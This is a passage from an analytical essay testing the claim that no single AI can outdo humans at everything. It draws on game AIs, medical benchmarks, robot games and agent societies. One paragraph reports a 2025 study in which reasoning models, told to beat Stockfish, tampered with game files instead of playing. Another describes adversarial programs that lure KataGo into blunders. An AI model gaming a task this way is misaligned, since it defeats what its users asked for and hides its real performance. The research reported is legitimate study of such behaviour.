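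A machine could outdo people even if it had exactly our balance of strengths and weaknesses. Kaura borrows Bostrom's idea of a speed superintelligence, a mind no cleverer than a bright human but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in about nine hours. Arguments about the best balance of abilities don't rule out such a mind, because it would have made the same tradeoffs as we have. Signal speed alone won't produce it, though, because brains make up for slow parts by running an enormous number of them at once.

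### A mind on 25 watts

The brain's low energy use is also the best evidence that evolution did something very well. Kelly's *Most Improbable Agent of You* (October 2026) describes the brain as a supercomputer that runs on only 25 watts and is more powerful than most AIs. Other estimates are closer to 20 watts. According to All Things Distributed's *The oldest architecture in computing* (2026), a single high-end graphics chip can draw 700 watts and needs hundreds of thousands of training rounds to learn the video game Pong, which a person picks up in a handful of tries. The Pong comparison is a little unfair, since the person has already spent years watching things move and bounce.

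Kelly makes a similar point about bodies in *Robot Basketball*, another post on The Technium. He writes that a person needs less than 100 watts to walk and a machine about 500. He has bet that robots won't beat the best human players by 2040, because it is hard to combine sprinting, jumping, dribbling and shooting in one machine "without too many tradeoffs". Yet he acknowledges that humans are an "existence proof" that one body can combine these skills, and he thinks a specialized machine will inevitably play better than people at some point.

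People are still very hard to beat on skill per watt. This matters for Kelly's argument about cost, because a machine that needed a power station would be too expensive to replace a plumber. But his third claim is about who does things better, regardless of energy use. A gigawatt data center uses as much power as 50 million brains at 20 watts each, so an AI can be much less efficient than a brain and still have far more computing capacity. MindBlog's *Minds run on 20 watts* (2026) summarizes an essay by David Colaço and Philipp Haueis, who criticize most models of the mind for leaving out metabolism, although the brain must constantly feed itself, make repairs and clear waste. If they are right that metabolism shapes how we think, some features of human thought may be ways of saving energy, and a machine with plenty of power wouldn't need them.

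The brain also gives us a reason to expect more efficient machines, since it shows that human intelligence can run on 25 watts. Kelly himself expects the gap to narrow. He writes that the computing an AI needs for a given level of ability has been halving about every eight months, and that a model as capable as today's best could run on a personal device within a few years.

### Tardigrades and squirrels

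In his essay for The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel compares superintelligence to a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal known for surviving extreme conditions), multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel argues that nobody could build such a creature, even though it can be defined, because a change that helps in one environment will often, perhaps always, hurt in another.

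Kaura replies that human civilization already comes fairly close. People have moved into almost every part of the world that interests them, using clothes, boats and houses rather than evolving a new body for each place. Tardigrades may survive disasters that would kill us all, but people could clear a square kilometer of tardigrades if they wanted to, which tardigrades couldn't do to people. This argument is about civilization, since one person alone would have little hope of clearing that area. For the same reason, it may be better to compare humanity with many copies of an AI working together.

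Hoel is probably right that no organism could be the fittest everywhere, but people became powerful without being the fittest everywhere. The same point applies to minds, as in Kelly's example of the squirrel. Even if squirrels are better than people at remembering where acorns are, that memory doesn't protect them when people cut down the oak, and people have far more power over squirrels than squirrels have over people.

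## Evidence from AI systems

### What the narrow champions proved

When Kelly's essay appeared in April 2017, each machine that could beat the best people at a task did only that task. Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and in 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had won four games out of five against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. These wins showed that human play was well short of the best possible at both games, even after centuries of study. They did not show whether one machine could have many such abilities, because in the budget model all of each machine's units went to one ability.

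Hoel thought a study of video games gave the answer. He credits it to Julian Togelius of New York University without naming a paper, but he probably means *Matching Games and Algorithms for General Video Game Playing* (2016), by Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues. They had 23 programs play 49 simple arcade-style games, 25 times each. The best program, NovTea, won 637 of its 1,225 attempts. Even within the groups of similar games where it led, it was the top program in only about a third of the games. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which uses the same data, states more generally that no algorithm dominates all the others.

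That is true, but a program that moved at random won 122 times, so one program can be five times as successful as another without being best at everything. Many of the failures don't look like tradeoffs either. Of the 49 games, 22 were hard for all the programs, including four that no program ever beat. In CamelRace, the player wins by holding down the right arrow for a long time. People find this easy, but programs that search through possible moves struggle because the reward is too far ahead. A program that loses at CamelRace is simply weak at it and hasn't given up skill there to get better at something else.

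In December 2017, eight months after Kelly's essay, DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a single learning method that reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But each game needed its own trained network, so every finished player was still a specialist. A 2020 survey, *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond*, still listed learning any new game quickly as an unsolved problem.

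### Generalists against specialists

Kelly's second claim is that a generalist cannot match the best specialist in each specialty. Hoel went further in 2017, writing that specialized networks were already replacing generalists, meaning people. The Intrinsic Perspective later republished his essay. Since 2017, general-purpose language models have taken over much of the work that specialized language programs used to do.

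A general AI model has outscored one specialized for medicine on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general language model trained further on medical material, scored 86.5%. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, report that the general model GPT-4 scored 90.2% with no extra medical training. Their software showed GPT-4 similar solved questions, asked it to reason step by step, and combined several of its answers.

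Two companies' models differ in many ways besides specialization, so Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) ran a fairer test in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, comparing medical models with the models they were adapted from. On exam-style questions, when each language model saw three worked examples first, the medical version was better in 12.1% of comparisons, about equal in 49.8% and worse in 38.2%.

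General AI models seem to play chess far worse than specialised engines. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, told general models to win against Stockfish, a free chess engine far stronger than any person. Several of the models often tried to tamper with the game's files instead of trying to win by good moves. The study didn't measure how well they could play, but a tournament among general models in August 2025 gives some idea. Magnus Carlsen, commentating on the final, guessed that the winner, OpenAI's o3, played at a rating of about 1,200. Strong club players are rated near 2,000 and the best engines above 3,500.

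General models have improved enormously since 2025, so these results are weak evidence of the size of the gap today. There is still good reason to expect a gap in chess to last, because Stockfish can examine millions of positions in a second on an ordinary computer, while a language model does billions of calculations to produce one word. Medical exam questions draw on wide reading and ordinary reasoning, which general training provides. So the second claim seems right for tasks that reward repeating a narrow calculation very fast, but at least sometimes wrong for tasks where knowledge from other fields helps.

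### Whether a second skill damages the first

Those comparisons can't show why one model did better than another. If the second claim rests on a real tradeoff, training a network on an additional task should make it worse at the tasks it could already do, and using a bigger network should not prevent this.

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*. They ran more than 250 training experiments with seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images, computer code and descriptions of molecules. The networks had from 8 million to 30 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained networks on single kinds of data and on pairs to measure whether two kinds helped or hurt each other.

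In small networks, learning one kind of data often interfered with learning another. This interference weakened as the networks and the amount of data grew, and for some pairs, learning both kinds together improved performance on each. Aghajanyan and colleagues used this pattern to predict that a network with 30 billion parameters would benefit from learning speech and text together. They trained one, and it did better than the corresponding networks trained on only speech or only text.

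The experiment measured the interference that Goldfeder and colleagues worried about under controlled conditions, and much of it came from networks being too small. Larger networks may not remove it for every pair of skills, since speech and text have a great deal in common, while predicting protein structures and folding laundry may not. But the experiment counts against the strong form of Hoel's principle, that adapting a network to one thing necessarily handicaps it at another.

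### How far one model reaches

On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the set of links with the least total length that connects all the points of a network. Computer scientists had wanted for decades to solve it in linear time, meaning that a network with twice as many links takes about twice as long. They did so in the 1990s with an algorithm that relies on random choices, which the new algorithm doesn't need. According to Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and they verified, simplified and clarified the work.

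Astra is a general-purpose model, and generations of specialists had failed to find this algorithm. In medicine, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) described MAI-DxO, an AI system that worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases it was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians who could look things up. The physicians were generalists, so the result doesn't show that the system beats the best specialist for each disease. An earlier version was a layer of software that had a language model play a panel of doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) found that o3 got about 79% of the hard cases right without the panel and up to 85.5% with it, so most of the skill was already in the general model.

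The Epoch Capabilities Index gives broader evidence than two impressive results, which could be isolated strengths. The research group Epoch AI gives each model a single number for ability and each benchmark, or standard test, a number for difficulty, choosing the numbers that best account for all the scores. A single scale works only if models that are better at one test tend to be better at the others, and they do. Epoch AI (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, and soon afterwards reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

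In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch looked for patterns in AI models' benchmark scores that general ability doesn't explain. The main one distinguished models that were good at long tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and mathematics. He named it after Anthropic's Claude models, which fitted it best. The pattern could reflect a tradeoff between these abilities, or Anthropic could have worked harder on some than on others.

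As with human test scores, the correlation can't rule out tradeoffs inside each model, since newer models usually have more computing power and better training. But these resources are growing fast, and Kelly's third claim depends on whether they can exceed those of the human mind. A more serious weakness of the index as evidence against Kelly is that it covers only what people have put into benchmarks, which leaves out practical skills, such as plumbing, that nobody can master by answering questions.

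### Strange weaknesses

Current models still perform far better than people on some tasks and worse on others. One weakness is guessing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often a model that doesn't get the answer right gives a wrong one instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the same model that found the spanning-tree algorithm.

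Ability doesn't seem to require guessing, so this doesn't help Kelly's argument. In late October, Artificial Analysis reported guessing rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The report's title, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, suggests that a model can lead the field without guessing often. The differences are more likely to come from how each company trains its models than from any law about minds. The test also didn't include people, who sometimes guess too.

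The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think we should expect AI systems to have uneven abilities. They call typical human thinking "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence", which can combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. An image program might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that such a mistake doesn't disprove the program's general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't disprove ours. Likewise, a brilliant result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that a system is good at everything else.

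Even an AI that excels at a single game can make basic mistakes in it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by luring it into blunders that a decent amateur would avoid, and human players then learned to use the same trick. KataGo was still far better than people at ordinary Go, so whether it was better at Go than people depends on who is playing it and how.

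Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with much of Kelly's third claim. They expect people to keep some strengths as long as our architecture differs from AI's. That is a reasonable forecast for the near future, but a difference in design doesn't guarantee an advantage. Stockfish works nothing like a grandmaster's brain, yet no grandmaster has kept an edge over it in any important part of the game. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that abilities can't be fairly combined into a single score, but Pareto dominance doesn't require one.

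### Running, beans and basketball

Kelly named two gaps in early 2026, and the one in physical skill has narrowed unevenly. More than 2,000 robots took part in the second World Humanoid Robot Games, in Beijing that August. Gil (2026), in *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match*, reports that a Tiangong Ultra robot ran 100 meters in 9.39 seconds, against Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Walia (2026), in *China is exploring humanoid robots for war*, reports a time under nine seconds for a Tiangong Ultra at the games. Another finished the 400 meters in 38.15 seconds, almost five seconds faster than the human record.

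Robots are much further behind at using their hands. Eight of the events tested dexterity with tasks such as opening lids, connecting cables and picking up beans with tweezers, which Gil says are far harder for robots than running. The rules also suggest that these tasks are harder. Robots had to run, dance and play soccer and table tennis on their own, but teams could steer them by remote control in jumping, weightlifting and kickboxing. In the household and factory events, a robot that needed remote control earned half credit.

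These results don't suggest that running fast makes a robot less dexterous. A video in McAllen (2026), *Robots just held their own (very chaotic) athletic games*, shows a robot called TianGong 3.0 lifting a barbell overhead. According to the caption, it did so without remote control after dominating the sprints. Human sprinters and weightlifters train for years to build different bodies, so a design that does both is weak evidence against Kelly's argument, though lifting a barbell is much easier than lifting a record weight.

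Kelly has bet the writer Craig Mod that robots won't beat the best basketball players by 2040. Mod felt sure they would do it soon, and on The Technium Kelly calls that prediction reasonable, given how fast robots have improved at sprinting and kicking balls. If Kelly loses, somebody will have built a combination of abilities that his rule makes difficult. But he could win either because of a tradeoff or because fourteen years wasn't long enough, so the bet tests his timetable better than his rule.

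### Learning without forgetting

The other gap is continuous learning. A network that learns one task and then another often loses the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This is a real drawback of adding skills, but it comes from learning them in sequence. Networks that learn both tasks together can often keep both, as the speech and text experiments showed.

In *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) trained image networks to sort one set of pictures and then another, and measured how much worse they got at the first. Networks that had already trained on a large, varied collection of images forgot much less than networks that started from scratch, and the bigger ones forgot least. By contrast, in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, Luo, Yang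 and colleagues (2023) found that among language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones forgot more, perhaps because they performed better to begin with. Both studies used models that are tiny by the standards of 2026, so it would be rash to rely on either.

Developers can also work around the problem by letting an AI keep notes. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) mentions OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that persist on a computer. An agent is an AI that carries out tasks by itself, and one that persists can read its notes on what went wrong the day before. The network itself doesn't change, so the agent has a record of its mistakes but doesn't become more skilled. That may be good enough for office work, but probably not for manual work such as plumbing. Kelly's argument holds up better here than it does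 for running.

### What counts as one mind

The video-game study that Hoel cited also contains evidence against his view, because a generalist made of two specialists beat all of the study's 23 programs. Bontrager and colleagues wrote a program that picks one of two others to play each game. If the player's character can die and has a "use" button, it picks adrienctx, and otherwise it picks NovTea. This crude rule won 695 games, against 637 for NovTea and 496 for adrienctx. The researchers seem to have made the rule from the same games they scored it on, so it might do less well on new ones.

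Kaura foresaw AIs that can call on specialist programs, and they are now common. A language model that plays chess badly can run Stockfish or write its own chess engine. A generalist that can call the best specialist will match it, apart from the time and money the call takes. The generalist also has to know when to call, and Bontrager and colleagues found this hard, because the features of a game that they could measure were poor predictors of which programs would do well at it.

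An obvious objection is that letting an AI use Stockfish is cheating, because a human could use it too, and then they would draw. That seems fair when comparing minds, and it means that tools alone can't put an AI ahead of people who have the same tools. But an AI can use a tool within milliseconds, thousands of times in a row, while a person mostly gets in the way, as someone who plays chess by copying Stockfish's moves contributes little.

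Researchers at Google have extended the idea from tools to groups of agents. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, suggest that general AI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes their remark that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", because the models and software inside it keep regrouping to suit the situation. Bratton and colleagues add that well-organized groups can often outperform single models that are nominally smarter. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, another essay for the institute, lists better coordination between agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new technical approaches and AI that improves itself.

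Evans and colleagues also find societies inside single models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their thinking before they answer, and this text includes exchanges in which one voice proposes something and another objects. When researchers encouraged these exchanges, accuracy on hard problems improved. Nobody had trained the models to produce them, but they became more common with training that rewarded only correct answers. Evans and colleagues conclude that the old picture of the singularity, in which one huge mind makes itself godlike, is "almost certainly wrong".

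Kelly would agree, and this supports his picture of many small minds, but it doesn't save his claim that no one entity will do all we do better. In his 2017 essay he called human minds "societies of minds", a phrase he borrowed from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. If a person made of many specialized parts counts as one entity, then so does an AI made of many specialized parts, provided they work together as closely. A single company's system with one set of goals and a thousand specialists would plausibly count, and the people competing with it would have little reason to care how many minds it contained. A loose market of rival AIs with different owners wouldn't count, because its parts wouldn't work together closely enough.
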